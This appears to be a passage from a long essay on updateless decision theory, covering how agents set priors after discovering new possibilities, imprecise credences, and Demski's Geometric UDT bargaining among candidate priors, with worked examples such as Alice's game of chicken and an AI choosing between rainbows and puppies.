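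Permissivism also weakens a defense that Macé and colleagues give of their proposal. They accept that others can exploit an open-minded agent, on the grounds that an agent aware of crazy types from the start would have wanted to swerve too. That agent would have wanted to swerve if its prior for the crazy type were 0.15, but not if it were 0.05. When one reader complained that an Alice who backs down has given the crazy type too much weight, the authors replied that they weren't sure what "too much" meant. On the Uniqueness Thesis, it means more than the one rational value, while for a permissivist, 0.15 is too much only if it falls outside the permitted range.

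Pettigrew's account makes convenient choice harder to criticize, because it allows an agent to switch from one rational prior to another without new evidence or a new idea. Pettigrew considers an objection to such switching. Suppose Alice, having thought of the crazy type, holds 0.05 for a while and then switches to 0.15. By squared error, she would have been more accurate overall if she had held 0.10 throughout.

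| | 0.05, then 0.15 | 0.10 both times |
|---|---|---|
| **Total error if the predictor is crazy** | 1.625 | 1.62 |
| **Total error if the predictor is normal** | 0.025 | 0.02 |

Pettigrew replies that by the time Alice considers switching, she can no longer change her earlier credence, and keeping 0.05 isn't sure to be better than moving to 0.15. This seems right for an ordinary agent, but an updateless agent doesn't care that it is too late to change something, which is why it pays Omega. It judges whole policies from the outset, and judged that way, a plan to switch is certain to be worse. So an updateless Alice has a reason to stick to whatever weight she settles on, at least until she learns of a new possibility or a better principle. This doesn't help her with the first choice, which she makes when the predictor has already dared.

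Even if the Uniqueness Thesis were true, Alice could still convince herself that a convenient but wrong number was correct, though someone could in principle point out her mistake.

The problem arises only when the permitted range includes the point at which her decision changes. If a crash meant a loss of 5 instead of 10, that point would be 1/5, and she would dare at every value from 0.05 to 0.15. As a check, Alice can try to set p(C) without looking at the payoffs, since they have nothing to do with how common crazy drivers are. If her estimate changes whenever the payoffs do, she is choosing it for its consequences.

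### Fixing the rule in advance

A more thorough safeguard would be to choose the rule for setting priors before the game. Suppose two rules seem equally good to Alice but would later give priors of 0.05 and 0.15. She could toss a coin to pick one. The choice would be arbitrary, but she couldn't make it to suit herself, because she wouldn't yet know what the predictor had done or even which hypotheses she would need the rule for. A predictor that knew the rule would also know what she would do when she thought of the crazy type.

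A rule chosen in advance may still leave the agent room for discretion. For instance, if the rule is to use the share of past opponents who never backed down, she has to decide whether to count only drivers or also people she has haggled with. If she never chose a rule, she has to ask which one she should have chosen, and she can again pick the answer that suits her.

The more serious difficulty is that open-minded agents may revise their principles on reflection, so Alice could reconsider the rule only when she dislikes the result.

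She could do this without accepting a bad argument. Suppose each time she reconsiders, the new figure is as likely to be above 1/10 as below it. If she keeps the first figure, she swerves half the time. If she allows herself up to three attempts and stops as soon as one lets her swerve, she swerves seven times out of eight. Each attempt may be reasonable, and the bias comes entirely from when she stops. She could guard against it by deciding beforehand how much to reflect, or by reflecting as hard when she likes the answer as when she doesn't.

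She might not keep to such a policy, and she could also revise the policy itself. But she can ask of each revision whether she would have found the argument for it just as persuasive if the predictor had swerved. Her reason for giving up the principle of indifference passes this test, because counting cars by color is arbitrary whatever the predictor does. That revision lowered p(C) from 0.5 to 0.04 and committed her to daring when she would rather have swerved, so she is very unlikely to have made it for convenience.

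## Using a set of priors instead of one

If Alice has no good reason to favor 0.05 over 0.15, or either of them over the numbers in between, she could decline to pick one. Her beliefs would then consist of a set of probability functions containing every prior she can't rule out. Philosophers call such credences imprecise, and economists say that the agent faces ambiguity. Permissivism is different because it lets one agent hold 0.05 and another hold 0.15, while an agent with imprecise credences holds neither.

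To construct a hindsight set, Alice starts with all the priors she could have over the predictors she is now aware of and discards those that conflict with something she accepts. Suppose, with invented figures, that she concludes from accident records from before the game that at least 5% of drivers are crazy, and that she thinks such drivers crash too often to make up more than 40%. She then keeps every prior with p(C) between 0.05 and 0.4.

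### Keeping the ratios in every prior

An agent can apply reverse Bayesianism to each prior in its set. Suppose the filmgoer gave thriller a probability of 0.6 and comedy 0.4, and now thinks drama should get between 0.1 and 0.5. Each prior in the new set then gives drama some probability d in that range, thriller 0.6(1 − d), and comedy 0.4(1 − d).

| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
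| **Lowest weight on drama** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| **Highest weight on drama** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The ranges for thriller and comedy overlap, but every prior in the set makes thriller one and a half times as likely as comedy. Consider a bet that wins $2 on a thriller, loses $2.50 on a comedy and does nothing on a drama. It is worth

(1 − d) × (0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $2.50) = $0.20 × (1 − d),

which is positive for every d in the range, so the filmgoer should take it. Someone who wrote down only the ranges would also have to allow for thriller at 0.30 and comedy at 0.36, which would make the bet a bad one. The set therefore has to consist of whole probability functions, because separate ranges lose the ratios.

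Schipper's agent with slight doubts switched priors because it acted on the single most probable one. An agent that attaches no probabilities to the priors in its set can't make this mistake. If the set contains an even prior and one that makes thriller twice as likely, the ratio is either 1:1 or 2:1, no matter how many versions each prior splits into.

### Choosing a policy with a set of priors

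By Alice's set, always daring is worth between −4 and −0.5, and swerving when dared is worth −1. Three common rules for choosing with a set are:

- *Maximality* permits a policy unless some other policy is better by every prior in the set.
- *E-admissibility* permits a policy if it is best by at least one prior in the set.
- *Maximin* ranks policies by their lowest expected utility across the set. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* traces it to a 1989 model by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler.

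Alice's range includes values on both sides of 1/10, so maximality and E-admissibility permit both policies. Maximin compares −4 with −1 and selects swerving.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when a compromise between two policies is available. Suppose that, for a fee of 0.02, someone will toss a fair coin before the game to choose between Alice's two policies, and the predictor will see the result. The coin toss is worth −5p(C) − 0.52. It beats daring if p(C) is above 0.104 and beats swerving if p(C) is below 0.096, so neither policy beats it under every prior in the set, and maximality permits it. But it is not the best of the three under any prior, so E-admissibility rules it out.

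Maximin depends only on the top of Alice's range, because daring does worst there. A less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. Daring falls short by 3 when p(C) is 0.4, and swerving falls short by 0.5 when p(C) is 0.05, so this rule also selects swerving. In general, Alice swerves under this rule if the midpoint of her range is above 1/10.

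| Range for p(C) | Maximality and E-admissibility | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05 to 0.09** | dare | dare | dare |
| **0.05 to 0.12** | either | swerve | dare |
| **0.05 to 0.4** | either | swerve | swerve |
| **0.15 to 0.4** | swerve | swerve | swerve |

The two rules that give Alice a definite answer do so by reducing her set to one number, either the top or the middle of the range. The other two give her no answer whenever the range includes 1/10.

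Maximin also puts Alice at a strategic disadvantage. The less she knows about crazy drivers, the higher the top of her range is likely to be, and the more readily she swerves. A normal predictor that knows this will dare and leave her with −1. But an updateless agent that uses maximin can still act differently from one that updates. If the probability of meeting No-mega is between 0.1 and 0.6, paying Omega is worth at least $1,980 and refusing might be worth only $1,000, so the agent pays.

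### The case against exact numbers

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly. Clifton concludes that nearly everyone already accepts some imprecision and that the disagreement is about how much.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether a person must always judge one outcome to be more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely, or may instead suspend judgment. Suspending judgment differs from thinking the two equally likely, as a small change to Alice's payoffs shows. If p(C) were exactly 1/10, she would be indifferent between her policies, and if backing down lost her 1.01 instead of 1, she would dare. With a range of 0.05 to 0.4, she can't say which policy is better, and the extra 0.01 doesn't change that.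 The range seems a better description of someone who has no idea how common crazy drivers are.

Alice could instead take a weighted average of the candidates, as Meacham suggests. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and Awareness*, object to a similar proposal, using the example of an epidemic. Trials of a hygiene campaign in several countries have given success rates that differ too much to be due to chance, and a policy-maker doesn't know which country is most like their own. The policy-maker could average the rates, but the weights would be guesses, and another policy-maker with different guesses would have no reason to accept the result. A range from the lowest rate to the highest doesn't require these guesses.

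Unawareness makes the problem worse. An agent that has just discovered a gap in its prior should suspect that there are others, and it has even less basis for weighing possibilities it still can't describe. Richard Bradley's 2017 book on decision theory allows for both imprecise credences and growing awareness. His rigidity condition doesn't fix the total credence that the old possibilities keep, so an agent could satisfy it with a whole set of priors. Steele and Stefánsson rely less on such constraints because they hold that awareness growth can change an agent's beliefs radically and unpredictably. If they are right, Alice can discard fewer priors for departing from her old ratios.

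### Whether discoveries create ambiguity

Economists have studied whether an agent that starts with a single prior should end up with a set of priors when its awareness grows. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, kept to single priors. They showed that stable attitudes to risk follow from Karni and Vierø's other axioms if the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after its awareness grows.

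Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, drop that assumption. Their agent has one prior before the discovery and may use maximin with a set of priors afterwards. Two conditions connect its preferences:

- *Unambiguity Consistency.* The old states remain unambiguous, though the new ones may be ambiguous.
- *Likelihood Consistency.* The old states keep their relative likelihoods.

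Suppose the filmgoer thinks of dramas and documentaries at the same time and gives them a combined probability of 0.25, but is sure only that each has a probability of at least 0.05. Every prior in the set gives thriller 0.45 and comedy 0.30, so both conditions hold. Under maximin, a bet that pays $100 on a drama is worth $5. A $100 bet on an old possibility with a probability of 0.10 would be worth $10, even though the probability of a drama ranges from 0.05 to 0.20. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid therefore interpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over new ones.

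Alice's set doesn't fit this model. If each unambiguous state has the same probability in every prior, the total probability of the new states is also the same in every prior, and only its division among them can vary. Alice has one new state and doesn't know how much probability it should get, so her probability for the normal predictor, an old state, ranges from 0.6 to 0.95. The filmgoer who gave drama between 0.1 and 0.5 also satisfies the second condition but not the first.

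Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also let the agent start with a set. They call the resulting rule reverse full-Bayesianism, after the "full Bayesian" rule, which conditionalizes every prior in a set on the evidence. If the agent conditionalizes every prior in its new set on one of the old possibilities being true, it should get the old set back. An open-minded agent that already had a hindsight set could use this rule the next time it discovered something.

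In the model of Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, awareness growth has the opposite effect. Their policy-maker knows that the hygiene campaign depends on public compliance but hasn't thought of household size. If households are small, the campaign always works with high compliance and works half the time with low compliance. If they are large, those figures fall to one half and zero. Combining this with how common high compliance is in each kind of household gives the campaign a 64% chance of success with small households and a 35% chance with large ones. The unaware policy-maker can't explain why the chance varies and so treats it as anything from 0.35 to 0.64. Once the policy-maker thinks of household size and gives small households a probability of 11/24, the range collapses to a single number:

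11/24 × 0.64 + 13/24 × 0.35 ≈ 0.48.

The collapse depends on the figure of 11/24, which the policy-maker could estimate from household data, but Alice has no such figure for crazy drivers. Thinking of a new factor can explain why an old probability was uncertain, but the uncertainty remains if the agent can't say how likely the factor is.

### Width and boundaries

Imprecise credences can leave an agent with no guidance. DiGiovanni accepts this for the long-term future, arguing that people might be clueless about how their decisions affect it if their estimates of those effects ought to be severely imprecise. A defender can say that the lack of guidance reflects how little the agent knows, and that the agent can decide on other grounds. Alice might, for instance, give some weight to a rule against endangering others. Even a wide set of priors rules out some policies. Under every prior in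 Alice's set, swerving when the predictor swerves and daring when it dares is worse than always daring.

This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Alice should dare, which the set was supposed to do. Her priors on either side of 1/10 still lead to opposite policies. If she can pick either policy after the predictor has dared, she will presumably pick the one that avoids a crash, just as she would by choosing a convenient weight.

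A second objection is that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. Alice could no more justify 0.4 over 0.41 than 0.15 over 0.16. A natural procedure is to set credences in the usual way and include every alternative wherever the choice seems arbitrary, but it can be just as unclear where a choice stops being arbitrary.

How much an arbitrary boundary matters depends on the decision rule. Suppose the range starts at 0.05 and its upper end moves from 0.099 to 0.101. Under maximin, Alice switches from daring to swerving, just as she would if a single prior had crossed 1/10. Under maximality, only daring was permissible before the move, and now swerving is too. The arbitrary boundary therefore does less harm under maximality, but only because maximality leaves more of the choice to Alice.

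### Evidence that doesn't narrow the set

A wide set of priors might not shrink as evidence comes in, a problem Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If the set includes every credence function compatible with the evidence, no realistic amount of further evidence will move some of them.

Suppose one of Alice's priors gives an estimate of 0.4, with the same weight as if it came from s drivers she had already seen. If she then watches 100 drivers and all are normal, the estimate drops to 0.4s / (s + 100).

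| s | Estimate after 100 normal drivers |
|---|---|
| **10** | 0.036 |
| **50** | 0.133 |
| **10,000** | 0.396 |

If her set has no limit on s, the top of the range stays at 0.4 whatever she sees. She could exclude the stubborn priors by limiting s, but Vallinder argues that it is hard to avoid inertia without giving up the reason for using a set, which was to respect the evidence. Before watching the drivers, she had no evidence for a limit of 10 rather than 50. Yet by maximin, she dares if the limit is 10 and swerves if it is 50.

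Some sets of priors avoid inertia. In *Learning under unawareness*, Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2022) describe an agent that starts in almost complete ignorance and discovers new actions and consequences through repeated experiments. Newly discovered states are ambiguous at first, but the agent's range of probabilities for them narrows as data accumulate and converges on the true probability. They get this result by building the set from a particular family of priors, so an agent that adopts their model needs a reason to prefer that family.

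Another remedy is to discard the priors that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose again that 40% of crazy drivers and 10% of normal ones have a dented bumper, and Alice sees a dent. If she conditionalizes every prior in her set, her probability that the driver is crazy ranges from 0.17 to 0.73. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she first discards every prior except the one that made the dent most probable, which has p(C) at 0.4. One dent therefore leaves her with a single probability, 0.73. Heyen shows that this tendency to select extreme priors can have odd effects. For example, one set of priors may contain another before the evidence but not afterwards.

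Alice can't use this remedy to construct her hindsight set. The prior that best predicts that a predictor would dare against her plan is also the one with p(C) = 0.4. If she kept only that prior, her view of what she should have believed before the predictor's move would depend on the move itself.

The only evidence that should narrow an updateless agent's hindsight set is evidence from before time 0. Later evidence may narrow an updating agent's wide set, but an updateless agent can only hope to narrow its set by finding better principles or re-examining what it knew at the start.

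### Inconsistency over time

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. Elga grants that evidence can be unspecific. If a stranger pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, for example, it is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. But an agent with a range of credences runs into trouble when it has to bet.

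Suppose the filmgoer's probability that the film won a prize ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone offers two bets, one shortly after the other.

| | Film won a prize | Film did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | −$10 | +$15 |
| **Bet B** | +$15 | −$10 |
| **Both** | +$5 | +$5 |

An agent with a single prior accepts A if its probability for a prize is below 0.6 and B if that probability is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. The expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50 across the filmgoer's set of priors. Maximality therefore permits the filmgoer to refuse A and then refuse B, although accepting both would have guaranteed $5.

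Choosing a policy at the outset removes this problem. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every prior in the set, so maximality rules out the policy of refusing both. It still permits accepting only one. If the filmgoer plans to refuse A and accept B, they have to accept B when the time comes. Elga objects to replies like this because someone who turned down A faces the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter. An updateless agent can answer that it evaluates whole policies, which is also why it pays Omega.

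Rebuilding the set can bring the problem back. Suppose that after refusing A, the filmgoer thinks of drama, which has no bearing on prizes. An open-minded agent, as Macé and colleagues define it, then looks for the best policy consistent with its past choices. The filmgoer can no longer accept both bets, and neither of the two remaining policies is better under every prior. The filmgoer may therefore drop the plan, refuse B and end up with nothing.

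A single prior doesn't fully protect an open-minded agent either. If the discovery lowered the agent's probability of a prize from 0.7 to 0.3, it too would refuse both bets. But it would have changed its mind about prizes, whereas the filmgoer with a set of priors can abandon the plan because of an irrelevant idea. Maximin prevents this particular failure because, both before the discovery and after it, it selects accepting both bets.

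A filmgoer who prefers maximality could add a rule to keep the current policy unless every prior in the new set favors another one. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar preference for the status quo. The filmgoer would then accept B as planned. But before Alice thought of the crazy predictor, she had planned always to dare, and some priors in her new set still favor daring. Under this rule she would dare, even if her range ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

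## Bargaining between candidate priors

An agent with several candidate priors could also look for a compromise policy that is acceptable under all of them. Demski developed this idea in two essays about updateless decision theory (UDT). The first, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an updateless agent still has to learn which prior to endorse. The second expresses this argument as a formula.

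### Lizard World

Standard examples of updateless choice rely on an assumption Demski finds implausible, that nothing else in the agent's prior bears on the decision. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone who follows the same policy as an agent that updates. An agent that updates would refuse to pay Omega. An updateless agent on Earth would therefore refuse too, if the lizards' reward is worth more than the $4,950 it would expect from paying. Although it can see that it is on Earth, it chooses by its prior, which gives Lizard World a probability of one half.

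The lizards affect every decision where updateless choice would make a difference, whereas No-mega affected only the decision about Omega. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and that a broad prior will contain many hypotheses as odd as Lizard Worlds. A commenter replied that Lizard Worlds matter only if they outweigh worlds that reward the opposite behavior. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the point, but still expected such worlds to influence an updateless agent more than its knowledge of its own world in many situations.

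Wei Dai doubted that the problem was specific to updateless choice. An ordinary Bayesian might never eat an apple because it gives a high prior to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Wei Dai asked why reasonable priors, if they solve that problem, wouldn't also solve this one. Demski answered that an agent that updates has more defenses. Evidence can lower the probability of the apple god, a preference for simple hypotheses counts against it, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. An updateless agent uses only the prior weight on the lizards, which evidence and corrections don't change. A preference for simplicity might reduce that weight, but Demski doubted that it would reduce it enough.

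Demski considers a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent updates after a delay. In week 100 it might choose policies using the beliefs it had in week 10, and in week 1,000 using those it had in week 100. Such an agent would eventually stop paying an Omega that kept asking about the same coin. Demski presents this only to show how badly ordinary UDT can fail to learn, not as a requirement of rationality.

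The usual objection to an agent that updates is that it has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results showing this for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Learning which prior to endorse

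Demski's main argument is a dialogue about an AI. Suppose its designers know exactly what people value and want it to use the human prior, but they have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. The AI will be able to find out that P₁ is correct. If it is updateless about which prior is correct and weights the two equally, it might follow a policy that is catastrophic according to P₁. So it should update on which prior is correct, even if it is updateless about everything else.

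Demski then applies this to people, who are also uncertain of their own priors, though less about what they believe than about which beliefs they ought to endorse. This is close to the reflection on principles that Macé and colleagues had already allowed for, as one of them pointed out in reply.

The other speaker in the dialogue objects that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since by its own lights no other beliefs are more useful. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Someone can trust a better-informed friend's forecasts over their own without knowing what those forecasts are. If P gives the person's credences and Q the friend's, this kind of trust amounts to

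P(X | Q(X) = y) = y.

Similarly, Alice can defer to the prior she should have had while still trying to work out what it is.

Martín Soto, another commenter, thought that no update is safe in general, because which prior the agent endorses is also a fact about the world, and something might punish the agent for updating on it. Demski was willing to assume that such cases don't arise in order to get clean results, and suggested that an agent could pay Omega on some visits and refuse on others. Soto answered that this spreads the trade-off over many decisions but doesn't reduce it in any one of them. Soto is right, but an agent facing many decisions might reasonably prefer to spread it.

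### Puppies and rainbows

Another objection was that ordinary UDT can already learn. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The policy "do the calculation, then open the envelope it shows to contain the $100" has the highest expected value under the prior, so an updateless agent follows it.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) accepts this in some cases but not others. In its example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will learn which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if they value puppies.

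| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Always make puppies** | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| **Make what people value** | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| **Make the opposite** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI makes what people value, just as if it had updated. But suppose people who value rainbows also want rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors".

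| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| **Always make puppies** | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| **Make what people value** | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| **Make the opposite** | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI now makes only rainbows, even when it is certain that people value puppies.

Demski doesn't want to give probability zero to nosy values, under which an agent cares about a world that doesn't exist. Demski's reasons are that one world can contain information about another, for instance if someone simulates it in detail, and that people who care about patterns in abstract mathematics already have values of this kind. Lizard World is the equivalent for beliefs, because what happens there depends on what the agent would do elsewhere. Demski thinks the whole problem can be restated as uncertainty about the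 correct prior.

### Geometric UDT

Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and applies the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing the gains from a deal.

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Take as the fallback, π_b, the policy of an agent that updates. This stands for what happens if the parties can't agree.
3. For each policy π, calculate how much better than the fallback it is by each hypothesis.
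4. Choose the policy for which the product of these gains is largest:

maximize Π [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)],

where Π means multiplying over all the hypotheses and E(u | H_i, π) is the expected utility of π if H_i is true.

The product favors policies that spread the gains, since it is zero if any one gain is zero. It also doesn't require a common scale. Counting every rainbow as worth twice as much would double the product for every policy, so the choice would stay the same.

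The formula must exclude any policy that leaves a party worse off than the fallback, a restriction negotiators would take for granted. As a commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. If the AI in the second table could also choose to make nothing, both hypotheses would lose, and the product would be (−100) × (−90) = 9,000. Without the restriction, that choice would beat every policy listed.

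In the first table, the fallback is to make what people value, and nothing improves on it. The fallback is the same in the second table. Always making rainbows changes the two values by +100 and −90, and always making puppies changes them by −100 and +90. If R and P are a policy's values by the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, every policy in that table, and every random mixture of them, satisfies

R/200 + P/180 = 1,

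so R can rise only if P falls. The fallback is therefore already Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy does better by one hypothesis without doing worse by another. There is nothing to negotiate, and the AI keeps to the fallback. (Making the opposite has the same values, so it needs a rule to break the tie.)

Demski's example therefore doesn't fit the description of the hypotheses trading some puppies for some rainbows. A trade requires the costs to differ between worlds. Suppose, using invented figures, that rainbows are worth 400 in the world where people value rainbows and 600 in the other, while puppies are worth 150 and 100 respectively.

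| Policy | By the rainbow hypothesis | By the puppy hypothesis | Expected value | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | +600, −100 |
| **Always make puppies** | 0 | 250 | 125 | −400, +150 |
| **Make what people value (fallback)** | 400 | 100 | 250 | 0, 0 |
| **Make the opposite** | 600 | 150 | 375 | +200, +50 |

Ordinary UDT makes only rainbows here. In each world, Geometric UDT makes the thing people there don't value, because that thing is easier to make there and, under both hypotheses, what is made in either world counts.

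### Honest and fair priors

The bargain in the last table is not the best policy at even odds, but it is the best at some other odds. Near the best deal, a small change in the gains changes the product in proportion to

(change in R) / 200 + (change in P) / 50.

No available change makes this positive, because otherwise a better deal would exist. So the deal also maximizes a weighted sum of R and P, with weights in the ratio 1/200 to 1/50, or 1 to 4. An ordinary updateless agent that assigned probability 0.2 to the rainbow hypothesis and 0.8 to the puppy hypothesis would choose the same policy and value it at 240. It would value always making rainbows at 200, and always making puppies at 200 too.

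Demski calls the agent's actual prior "honest" and the prior that justifies the bargain "fair". The complete class theorems guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some prior. Geometric UDT is updateless in that sense, though its choice may not be optimal for the honest prior.

In the second table, the fair prior gives puppies a weight of 10/19, because 9/19 × 200 and 10/19 × 180 are both about 94.7. Every policy in the table is then worth the same. An AI that simply adopted the fair prior could still choose to make only rainbows, so the prior allows the policy but doesn't favor it over the others.

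The fair prior also depends on the options. Its weight on puppies was 10/19 in one table and 0.8 in another, though the evidence about what people value was the same. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves, relatedly, that no rule for ranking options can both meet the paper's rationality condition and always agree with the Nash solution. A fair prior therefore can't be a hindsight prior, since its weight on crazy drivers could depend on how bad a crash would be for Alice. Demski is comfortable with this, because probabilities in UDT can partly express how much an agent cares about different possibilities.

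### Whether making only rainbows is right

One commenter thought the AI in the second table should make only rainbows. If people would want their values to prevail in both worlds, whatever those values are, there is no point in finding out which world is real, so the AI might as well make whatever takes fewer resources.

Demski replied that this is correct if the even odds describe what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about people's true values, Demski argued, making only rainbows risks a catastrophe for people who love puppies, and Geometric UDT is better by their true values "whatever they are". The table doesn't support that claim, because if people value rainbows, making only rainbows is worth 200 to them and the fallback is worth 100. Geometric UDT does guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than it would have with an AI that updates. In a draft that accompanied the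 reply, Demski came close to granting the commenter's point that tying an AI's goals to people's actual values is worthwhile only if those values aren't nosy.

A better defense is that the AI shouldn't rely on the even odds. An agent that used maximin across the two hypotheses would also reject making only rainbows, since that might be worth nothing. Another commenter suggested the simpler remedy of designing the AI to care only about matching the values it observes. That would protect people who love puppies, but it would override their values if those values really are nosy.

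### Opposed and divided hypotheses

Demski acknowledges that a single pair of directly opposed hypotheses can block every bargain. Suppose the AI also considers that people might want as many kittens as possible, or as few as possible. The rainbow and puppy trade doesn't affect kittens, so its four gains are 200, 50, 0 and 0. Their product is 0, the same as for the fallback, so the formula no longer ranks the trade above it. One could fix this by multiplying only the gains of hypotheses that can gain, while still not allowing the others to lose. But if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, any policy that is better by one hypothesis is worse by another. Demski suggests bargaining only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but doesn't explain how to choose it.

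The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior. Suppose an AI has 300 hours to spend on rainbows and puppies, each hour is equally productive, and the fallback is to make neither. The product is largest at 150 hours each. If the AI lists the rainbow hypothesis twice, rainbows get 200 hours. Demski offers a second version of the formula that reduces this problem by raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability:

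maximize Π [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)]^P(H_i).

If the two copies have probability 1/4 each and the puppy hypothesis has 1/2, the copies together count as much as one hypothesis with probability 1/2, and the division returns to 150 each. This version doesn't favor improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1, contrary to one commenter's worry, because doubling a gain of any size multiplies the product by 2 to the power of that hypothesis's probability.

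The exponents don't help when the parts of a hypothesis differ. If an agent treats Omega's coin toss as a single hypothesis, paying gains it an expected $4,950 over the fallback of refusing, so it pays. If it treats heads and tails as two hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so it refuses. The agent decides what to be updateless about by how it divides its prior, and the formula doesn't specify where to divide.

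*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) is the closest academic precedent. It applies Nash bargaining with the same exponents to someone unsure which moral theory is true, and shows that the answer can change when the agent considers several decisions together. In the coin case, suppose a second Omega makes the same offer with the sides reversed. An agent that considers the offers separately refuses both, because each costs $100 for nothing under one of the hypotheses. But accepting both gains $9,900 under each hypothesis.

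Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because no one can consider all their decisions at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They also object that the method counts staking a whole charity budget on a suitably weighted coin toss as no worse than splitting it. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected value.

### The choice of fallback

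Demski's first essay gives a rough example of bargaining with a different fallback. An agent starts with $500, and Omega will visit it five times about the same coin. The agent multiplies its final wealth under heads by its final wealth under tails, instead of averaging the two. This amounts to bargaining from a fallback of $0.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
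|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| **1** | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| **2** | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| **3** | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| **4** | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| **5** | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times. Paying twice is an appealing compromise for anyone who would pay Omega once but not forever, but it depends on the fallback of $0. If the fallback is to refuse every time, as in Geometric UDT, paying can only make the outcome under tails worse, so the agent never pays.

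When people bargain, the fallback is whatever happens if talks fail. Hypotheses don't really bargain, so there may be no fact about what their fallback is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst result for each party, a lottery that selects each party's preferred option with that party's probability, and doing nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) faces the same difficulty with agents who cooperate without communicating, and leaves the question for future work. Demski's choice of fallback at least has a rationale, since it ensures that, under any hypothesis about people's values, an updateless AI is at least as good for them as one that updates.

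### Adding a new hypothesis

*Geometric UDT* doesn't discuss what happens when an agent thinks of a new hypothesis, so the following is analysis and not a published result.

Before Alice thinks of the crazy predictor, she has one hypothesis, under which a policy of always daring does better than the fallback. She then adds the crazy predictor as a second hypothesis.

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
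|---|---|---|
| **Swerve when dared (fallback)** | −1 | −1 |
| **Always dare** | 0 | −10 |
| **Gain from always daring** | +1 | −9 |

Under one of her hypotheses, always daring is now worse than the fallback, so she swerves. She doesn't need a value for p(C) to decide this, but that doesn't solve the problem of how much weight to give the new hypothesis, because she would swerve even if only one driver in a million were crazy. The exponents make no difference, because they adjust the size of the gains and not the rule that no hypothesis may do worse than the fallback. A normal predictor could therefore make her back down just by mentioning a driver who never swerves, however unlikely such a driver is.

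Lizard World gains influence in the same way. The lizards reward the fallback, so any departure from it does worse under their hypothesis. An ordinary updateless agent ignores them if their probability is low enough and their reward isn't too large. Under Geometric UDT, any probability above zero is enough for them to stop the agent from paying Omega. With this fallback, bargaining therefore does the opposite of what Demski had hoped, which was to justify mostly ignoring such worlds because they demand too much.

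Alice might instead keep both types of predictor within each hypothesis and bargain between candidate values of p(C). The gain from always daring is then 1 − 10p(C). If the candidates are 0.02 and 0.08, the gains are 0.8 and 0.2, and she dares. If they are 0.05 and 0.15, the gains are 0.5 and −0.5, and she falls back to swerving. If her fallback were her original plan to dare, she would dare in both cases. With only these two policies, bargaining amounts to Bewley's preference for the status quo, with the fallback as the status quo. The weights matter only for choosing among departures from the fallback that are improvements under every candidate prior.
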